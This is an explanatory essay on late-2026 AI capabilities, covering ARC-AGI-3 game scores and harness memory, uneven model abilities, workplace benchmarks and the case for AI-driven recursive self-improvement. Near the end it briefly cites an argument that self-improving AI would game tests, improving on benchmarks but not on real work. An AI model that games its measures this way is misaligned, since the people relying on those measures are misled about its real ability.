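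| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In its list of results, ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the one with memory features. The standard test also changed slightly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a new prompt introduced in June invited models to carry notes forward, and ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models. The new prompt might explain a little of the rise, but not a jump from 0.43% to 62.7%.

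The ability is still far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10% in September.

### What went wrong in the spring

The early scores were so low that they showed little about why the models were failing. ARC Prize therefore studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three common mistakes, which it describes in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

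Most often, the models noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus had seen which key turned the container and which dipped it, but it never worked out how to use them together to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

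Winning a level sometimes reinforced a model's mistaken assumption about the game. In one game, Opus wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character, but still finished the first level in 37 moves. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game where objects moved as mirror images, it identified the mirroring, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

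The models had a handicap that no human tester had, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that AI relies on superficial similarities where people form abstractions.

### Forgetting after every move

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, because the model had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Bigio and Sanders traced much of the low score to two features of the standard harness.

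First, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move and kept only its moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so about 40 screens fill that space, and many games take longer than that.

A person in the same situation would be playing chess with a list of past moves and a few comments, but no memory of their plan.

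Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. They also replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement came entirely from the information the model could retain.

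This makes the spring analysis harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 tended to reopen questions it had half answered, which is what one would expect from a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning. It is less clear how much this applies to Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's interface may already have had some of the features that OpenAI's older one lacked.

ARC Prize had good reasons for a plain harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, up from zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. The harness contained its designers' ideas about how to play, and those ideas didn't carry over. After OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that ARC Prize reports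 the settings and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own methods for keeping reasoning and managing long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
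|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected how well Astra did. Astra did better with a good memory and no extra reasoning than with a poor memory and maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it wrote more of its thoughts in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

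Much of the coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also succeed with the standard harness. That harness measures how well a model chooses what to write down, which matters for any job too long for the context window.

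### A shorthand for each game

Astra's notes are a good example of what the spring models lacked. In a game where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In another game, it noted that on turn 5 the player stood at (24,20), carried nothing and faced west.

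Each note reduces a screen of 4,096 squares to the few facts that affect the next moves. This is abstraction in the ordinary sense, and Astra had to work out for itself which facts mattered. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. In July, for example, Opus 5 had written equations for reflections.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write programs and use them to search its whole history of play. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen, so it had in effect written a world model in code and was testing it as it played. The human testers had no computer or scratch paper, so this run measures Astra's ability with tools and can't be used to compare it with people.

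The comparison with people comes from the adapter, where Astra couldn't run its own code. At maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it eventually won.

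This refutes the claim that AI models can't learn a new environment efficiently within a session. The rules were different in every hidden game, and Astra had to discover them by playing. But Astra had an advantage over people, because ARC Prize asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on a game, while thinking longer did not lower Astra's score.

### Did the models practise?

Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since the summer of 2025, when ARC Prize released three games as a preview, so they could have trained models on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize tries to discount such preparation, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

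Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 had far outscored its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, but led it by much less on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

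That pattern fits training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a weak result on one unusual game might be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount.

In June, Tufa Labs led ARC Prize's own contest with a system that used an open model with 27 billion weights, according to ARC Prize. The system treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python code to choose its moves. Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56%, above Astra's score in the standard harness. Contestants could design their systems for these games, so this result is much weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

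Astra's result would still be meaningful if it had practiced on similar games, because the human testers had also played games before, and Dubey's experiment showed how much people depend on what they already know. But under Chollet's definition, if two learners achieve the same result, the one with more earlier experience is less intelligent. So without knowing what Astra trained on, nobody can say how intelligent it is by that definition.

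### Ordinary video games

Commercial games test some of the same abilities over much longer periods. Bigio and Sanders list several that GPT-5.6 Sol has played with some success:

- It finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen.
- It beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer.
- It solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player rewrites the rules by moving words around.

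Sol did all this, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its poor memory in the standard harness explains part of the gap, and familiarity with Pokémon probably explains some of the rest. Players have written many guides to the game, so a model trained on them starts with information about the goal and roughly how to reach it.

A more informative case is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, who posts demonstrations of new models, showed Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Sol couldn't have memorised the challenge, though much of what it knew about the first game would have helped. A single demonstration is also weak evidence of how often Sol would succeed.

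These results suggest that knowledge of similar games greatly helps AI, as it does people, but that the best models of late 2026 no longer depend on it completely.

### What it costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. Since people finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, each game finished by a human cost about $35.

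By that measure, Astra costs around ten times as much as a person. The real difference is probably smaller, because people would finish fewer of the hidden games. Cheaper runs are also possible, at least on the public games, which are easier. In July, a team including Jens Lehmann reported in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* a perfect score on the public games for $2,986, or about $119 a game. That system was purpose-built and the score is self-reported, but the result suggests that most of the cost isn't inherent in the task.

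ARC Prize also compares Astra's bill with the cost of the electricity a brain would use, about 0.067 cents a game. This makes people look almost free because it compares the price of a commercial service with the cost of raw energy. Anyone choosing between a person and an AI would need to count the person's wages.

### What the games leave out

When ARC-AGI-3 was new, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. Scores then rose about as fast as they could have. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress, but it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

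These positions are consistent, because the games are much simpler than most real situations. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and a player can often establish a rule from one observation. A new employee needs many observations to learn what works, because a request that succeeded on Monday may fail on Tuesday when a colleague is in a bad mood.

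The games also give clear feedback. Nobody tells the player the goal, but reaching a new level confirms that the player has found it. Many jobs have no such signal. A manager who misunderstands what a client wants can carry on for months before anyone notices. Each game also lasts only minutes, so a player can do well without carrying over what it learns from one task to the next.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require AI to come up with new ideas, whereas ARC-AGI-3 only requires players to discover rules that someone else wrote.

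## Why can AI solve famous problems and still fail easy ones?

Models that learn unfamiliar games faster than most people still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". This unevenness makes general intelligence harder to judge, because a person with one outstanding ability usually has others, which may not be true of an AI system.

### The best and the worst

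On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent groups said the next day that they had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In September, OpenAI's agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to open problems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

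Claude did more than fill in details. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

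Four days after the proof appeared, Google researchers published a test of things that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and requires the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best of 18 models did very well on a single try and noticeably worse when they had to be right every time:

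| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| All four variants right at least once in four tries | 100% |
| All four variants right on every one of four tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The strictest measure requires 16 right answers in a row for each family of questions. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would pass only about 61% of families. The leading models do much better, so their mistakes must cluster. At these rates, a typical leading model gives about 65 wrong answers out of 2,176, all within about 19 of the 136 families. It handles most kinds of easy question dependably, but on a few kinds it succeeds on one try and fails on the next.

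### How the designers chose the questions

The exam makes models look worse at easy questions than they are. Its designers wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and asked five models each question four times. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd.

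This filter removes nearly all the questions that models answer reliably. A question that each of the five models gets wrong once in a thousand tries has a 2% chance of being kept, while one that they each get wrong a quarter of the time is almost certain to be kept. The best models therefore presumably answer well over 97% of easy questions in general correctly.

The filter is less harsh on the newest models than on the ones the designers used. Some questions probably survived only because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, got them wrong once. Other tests of this kind also select for difficulty. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, states that its last filter only keeps the test hard for the models and has nothing to do with what people can do.

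An exam with such a filter is useful for finding where models go wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they do. Some people would also fail to meet its standard, since a tired person counting mugs in 16 photographs might well get one wrong.

### One success or no failures

Much of the contrast between the proof and the mugs comes from how many tries each task allows. Suppose a model succeeds at something with probability p, and each try is independent of the others. Then

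chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k tries = pᵏ

A model that finds the right step in a proof only 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of finding it at least once in 500 tries. If something can pick out the right answer from those tries, the model will almost always succeed. But even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-step job without a mistake, so it will almost always fail if nothing catches its errors.

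In mathematics, Lean can check which answers are correct, but for a bill, a booking or a count of mugs, the user usually sees one answer and has to trust it. Real attempts aren't independent, and the second calculation underestimates a system that can notice and correct its mistakes, as a careful worker does. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work among AI's weaknesses, along with counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space.

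Developers can train a model most heavily on tasks that a program can check and restart, such as mathematics problems. The same features let the model make repeated attempts at a problem and have each one checked.

Training data is the other common explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models are strongest in areas with vast amounts of it, such as general knowledge, reading and mathematics. People have written millions of pages of mathematics but hardly anything about which mugs in a photograph are steaming. This helps to explain why models find some easy things hard. It explains the Riemann proof less well, since no training data contained one. Claude learned the techniques from written mathematics, and probably found the proof in large part because it could try many combinations of them and discard the bad ones.

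### How weak is perception?

On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Most of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

The 73% partly reflects how many questions include a picture: 316 of the 544. Models got those questions wrong about twice as often as the text-only ones, or somewhat more often if some mistakes on picture questions had causes other than the picture. That is a real weakness, but models also made many mistakes on the text-only questions.

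More thinking helps much less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture presumably keeps reasoning from the mistake, whereas it can go back and check the words of a sentence it has misread.

Models do well on some perception tasks, though. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about where things are in a scene, sometimes after something moves. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% of questions about relations right, such as which object is closer or further left, while people got 87.2%. On questions that involve a threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, it got 85.6% and people got 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

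People made mistakes on this test too. When a movement changed which object was in front, they answered correctly only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer described the scene before the movement. That result alone could wrongly suggest that people don't understand space.

### Scoring ten abilities

A list of feats and failures can't show how broad a system is, because anyone can pick examples to suit an argument. The ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues is the best-known attempt at a fuller measure. Each ability is worth 10 points:

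| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, 19 came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. It missed points on retrieval because it still made up facts.

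These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and a newer model would probably do better. GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback, but Astra's success at games without instructions suggests that it could do this. A newer model's score for long-term memory is harder to guess, because the grader would have to decide whether notes in a file count as memory.

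The total also depends on the weights chosen. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which can hide a crucial weakness.

A deeper problem is that the tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists validated them on people, which doesn't establish that they are valid for AI. For instance, repeating a list of digits strains a person's memory, but a model with the list in its context window can copy it.

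### Office work and whole jobs

Tests of practical computer work give lower scores than tests of mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists three results for Astra:

- It completed 72.6% of tasks on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes each. Its predecessor managed 65.7% and took 75 minutes.
- It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks.
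- It scored 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps.

ShellBench, a newer test, is closer to a personal assistant's work. Agents have to deal with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or attempts at fraud. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed in over a third of their attempts. Astra did best, but when each task was repeated in three identical runs, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

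A human assistant would be fired for failures like these. In one task, agents failed 79.5% of the time to notice that someone had to pick up a child from school. In another, they recommended a duplicate or incorrect bill payment 40.3% of the time. The agents seem to have had more trouble noticing what mattered without being told than seeing the information.

Some of the failures come from the harness. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. The agents might also do better in some of the companies' own consumer products, which the testers didn't try.

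These are all tasks, and a job is more than a set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to testing a real job. Its 240 freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, took professionals about 29 hours on average. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved at most computer tasks since then, so this result is a poor guide to what Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do. But the agents of 2025 were already doing well on many shorter tests, so it does show how much scores on short tests and long projects can differ.

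### Is a jagged system generally intelligent?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks a truly general system shouldn't be this uneven. He says today's systems lack continual learning, long-range planning and consistency. In January 2025 he pointed out that a program could play Go like a world champion, and asked whether one could have invented the game, or arrived at relativity with only the information Einstein had. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard of creativity, because a person posed the conjecture.

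Consistency may be the easiest of the three gaps to close. On the strictest measure in Humanity's First Exam, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 18.6% and 92.4%, so better models of the current kind are far more consistent than weaker ones. Tests of continual learning show a much narrower range of success.

Others think general intelligence has already arrived. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued this in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. They don't think a machine has to be free of mistakes or good at everything to count as generally intelligent, because no person is. The human results on FlowBench support them. People scored 54% on a question about depth, and nobody would call them unintelligent for it. But unevenness matters more when a system can't fix it, and a released model often can't learn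 to stop repeating a mistake the way a person usually can.

DeepMind researchers have proposed levels of AGI instead of a yes-or-no test. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent AGI" would beat half of the people skilled at each task, across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert AGI" would beat 90% of them. The comparison is with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. In their 2025 update, the researchers rated AI as "emerging", which is below "competent".

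The consultancy Forrester uses the same word for something much weaker. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* credits Astra with building its own tools and learning new skills, though only for one session, and calls collaboration its weak point. To its credit, Forrester wrote its criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires only that a system work well within a specific domain under close supervision, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by "general".

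Company leaders have also set low bars for AGI. Before his September announcement, Jensen Huang told an interviewer that AGI already existed, on the basis that an agent might create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World, Greg Brockman set a higher standard: he expected AGI to remain jagged but to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. ShellBench results suggest that Astra doesn't meet that standard yet.

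Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, considers jaggedness a symptom of the wrong design. In his view, these models imitate and perform poorly outside their training data, a problem he wrote about in 1998. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that AI should too.

Marcus's predictions have a mixed record. In 2022 he argued that scaling was no law of nature and wouldn't solve the core problems. He later predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and it did disappoint many users at launch. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that progress came increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, which partly supports his view, but they also found that more computing power in pretraining still helped. Anyone who took his warnings to mean that language models would soon stall would have been badly wrong about 2026.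 Marcus could fairly reply that the Riemann proof came from a language model paired with a symbolic proof checker, a kind of hybrid he has recommended for years.

Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI won't manage most of a list of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Two of them look nearly done: learning a new video game within hours, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Forrester complains that several others would take superintelligence, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize is certainly a lot to expect of human-level AI. But the list also includes watching an unfamiliar film, following the plot and knowing when to laugh, which most people can do easily.

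## Could AI research close the gap by itself?

People may not have to invent human-like learning themselves. AI companies already use AI for much of their research, and a system that is good at research might discover a better way to learn even though it learns poorly itself. This is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how people who expect this think it will happen:

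1. AI becomes good enough at programming and running experiments to do AI research without people.
2. It creates training data and practice environments for the next generation of models.
3. Within months, it develops a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does.
4. Models with this algorithm quickly learn other kinds of work, and need only a little real-world experience to confirm that the algorithm works.

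The third step is the hardest to believe, but AI is better suited to AI research than to most other work. The research happens on computers, a program can measure many of the results, and a developer can rerun an experiment from the same starting point. Evolution also shows that a process can produce good learners without learning the way they do. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so it is a poor guide to how long an automated search would take.

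### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel has long argued that poor learning holds AI models back, so his change of view is a good test of the argument that AI research could close the gap by itself. At first, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century (Patel, 2025). He also took the companies' spending on expert-written training examples as a sign that they didn't expect to soon have a model that could learn any job by itself.

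Eleven months later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him most. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want methods that work.

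Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017, since researchers already knew about its central mechanism. A system that kept combining known ideas might have found it. But Douglas has the benefit of hindsight. Researchers at the time had many promising ideas, and it is unclear how many failures the system would have gone through first.

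In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that AI models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he no longer thinks a machine has to learn like a person to discover how to build one that does. He now thinks narrow skill at research is enough, because a better learning algorithm would be useful for everything.

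The mathematical results support this only indirectly. They show that AI can learn poorly and still solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and nobody has done the same for the problem of making a machine learn like a person.

### Choosing something to measure

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, thinks that turning vague aims into good measures is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts new text, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that a method can be useful far beyond the test it was developed on. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics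 and simple coding problems.

The second part of this reply is strong, but the video game example weakens Patel's argument. GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than the median person on most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, yet by Patel's own account it still can't do an ordinary editing job. So a model can do very well on a sensible measure of fast learning without learning the way people do.

Data efficiency is a better target, and AI has already made a little progress on it. The autonomous research system Qiushi Engine took the third step on a very small scale when it built a BabyLM entry, though the entry was only slightly ahead of the best one from anyone else.

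Learning on the job is harder to target because testing it is slow. Finding out whether a system keeps improving through six months of real work takes six months, however fast the automated researcher is. A simulated office would be quicker, but success there might not carry over to a real one.

### How much has research sped up?

The best outside estimate comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of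 it. If so, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

This effect is larger than some experts expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up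 the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other measures look more dramatic. They come from METR researcher Kwa (2026), The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Patel's November essay.

| Measure | Result | Source |
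|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR |
| Code added per day at Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Kwa |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity with its best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | The Indian Express |
| Work that Claude "leads" in Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 | Over 26%, up from under 1% in February | Patel |
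| Time AI agents spend working for OpenAI's research staff | 3.1 workdays for each human workday | OpenAI |

Most of these figures describe activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher can do at most twice as much work. Kwa argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

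Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took a little over six years, so he is predicting a sixfold speed-up, about three times what METR measured. But even doubling the pace of research could bring the missing kind of learning much sooner. If people would need 20 years to find it at the old pace, they would need 10 at twice the pace.

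Whether the speed-up will feed on itself is a separate question. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple loop shows what this could mean. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is k times as large. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, each improvement leads to another at least as large, so the improvements continue indefinitely. At a k of 0.2, the feedback adds a total of only 25% to the original improvement.

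METR's report has since made one of Naam's arguments out of date. He wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* His argument from diminishing returns still stands. The same article cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

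### Knowing what to try

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and when to give up on one. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people see it as the main remaining limit on automated research. OpenAI's figures fit this view. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But planning makes up only a minimal share of what its agents write, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

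John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made a similar point in a September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Schulman said that models have poor judgement and can't check their own work, so although they write far more code than a person, they don't make a researcher 100 times as productive. He described a cycle, which could repeat many more times, in which people greet each new model as AGI and find it rather dumb a month later.

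AI's research judgement seems to be improving. gentic.news reports that Anthropic internally compared models' and humans' choices of the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing a line of research that may take years to produce results. A developer can collect thousands of small decisions and their outcomes, but there are few examples of large ones.

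### Paying for the experiments

An AI system that is bad at choosing which research ideas to try can compensate by trying more of them, as long as each attempt takes little compute. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without training a model. But testing a learning method requires training a model with it, and a method that succeeds in a small model, such as Google's Hope, may not work in a large one. Even a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, which would limit how many methods they could test.

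OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it is not confident because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

This objection is weaker for data efficiency. A method meant to learn from 100 million words needs only that many for a first test, and BabyLM teams run such tests on small budgets. An automated researcher could run a great many of them for the price of one frontier model, though it would still have to confirm that the best methods work at full size.

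Better learning methods may also be hard to find however much computing power is available. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel takes this as good news for automation, because most of the gains came from filtering and generating data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But it also means that seven years of human research improved the learners themselves less than one might think, and the third step needs a better learner.

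### Practice in the world

An AI that did excellent research could still be bad at nearly everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that skill takes practice, and that AI companies don't have the material to practise most skills. Books and websites mostly describe work without recording the steps, so learning from them is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Learning more efficiently wouldn't help where there is nothing to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at tests without getting much better at the work they are meant to measure.

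Simulation doesn't solve this, according to Reed, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether it is simulating the task correctly. Even in coding, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts, such as how customers will respond to a new product.

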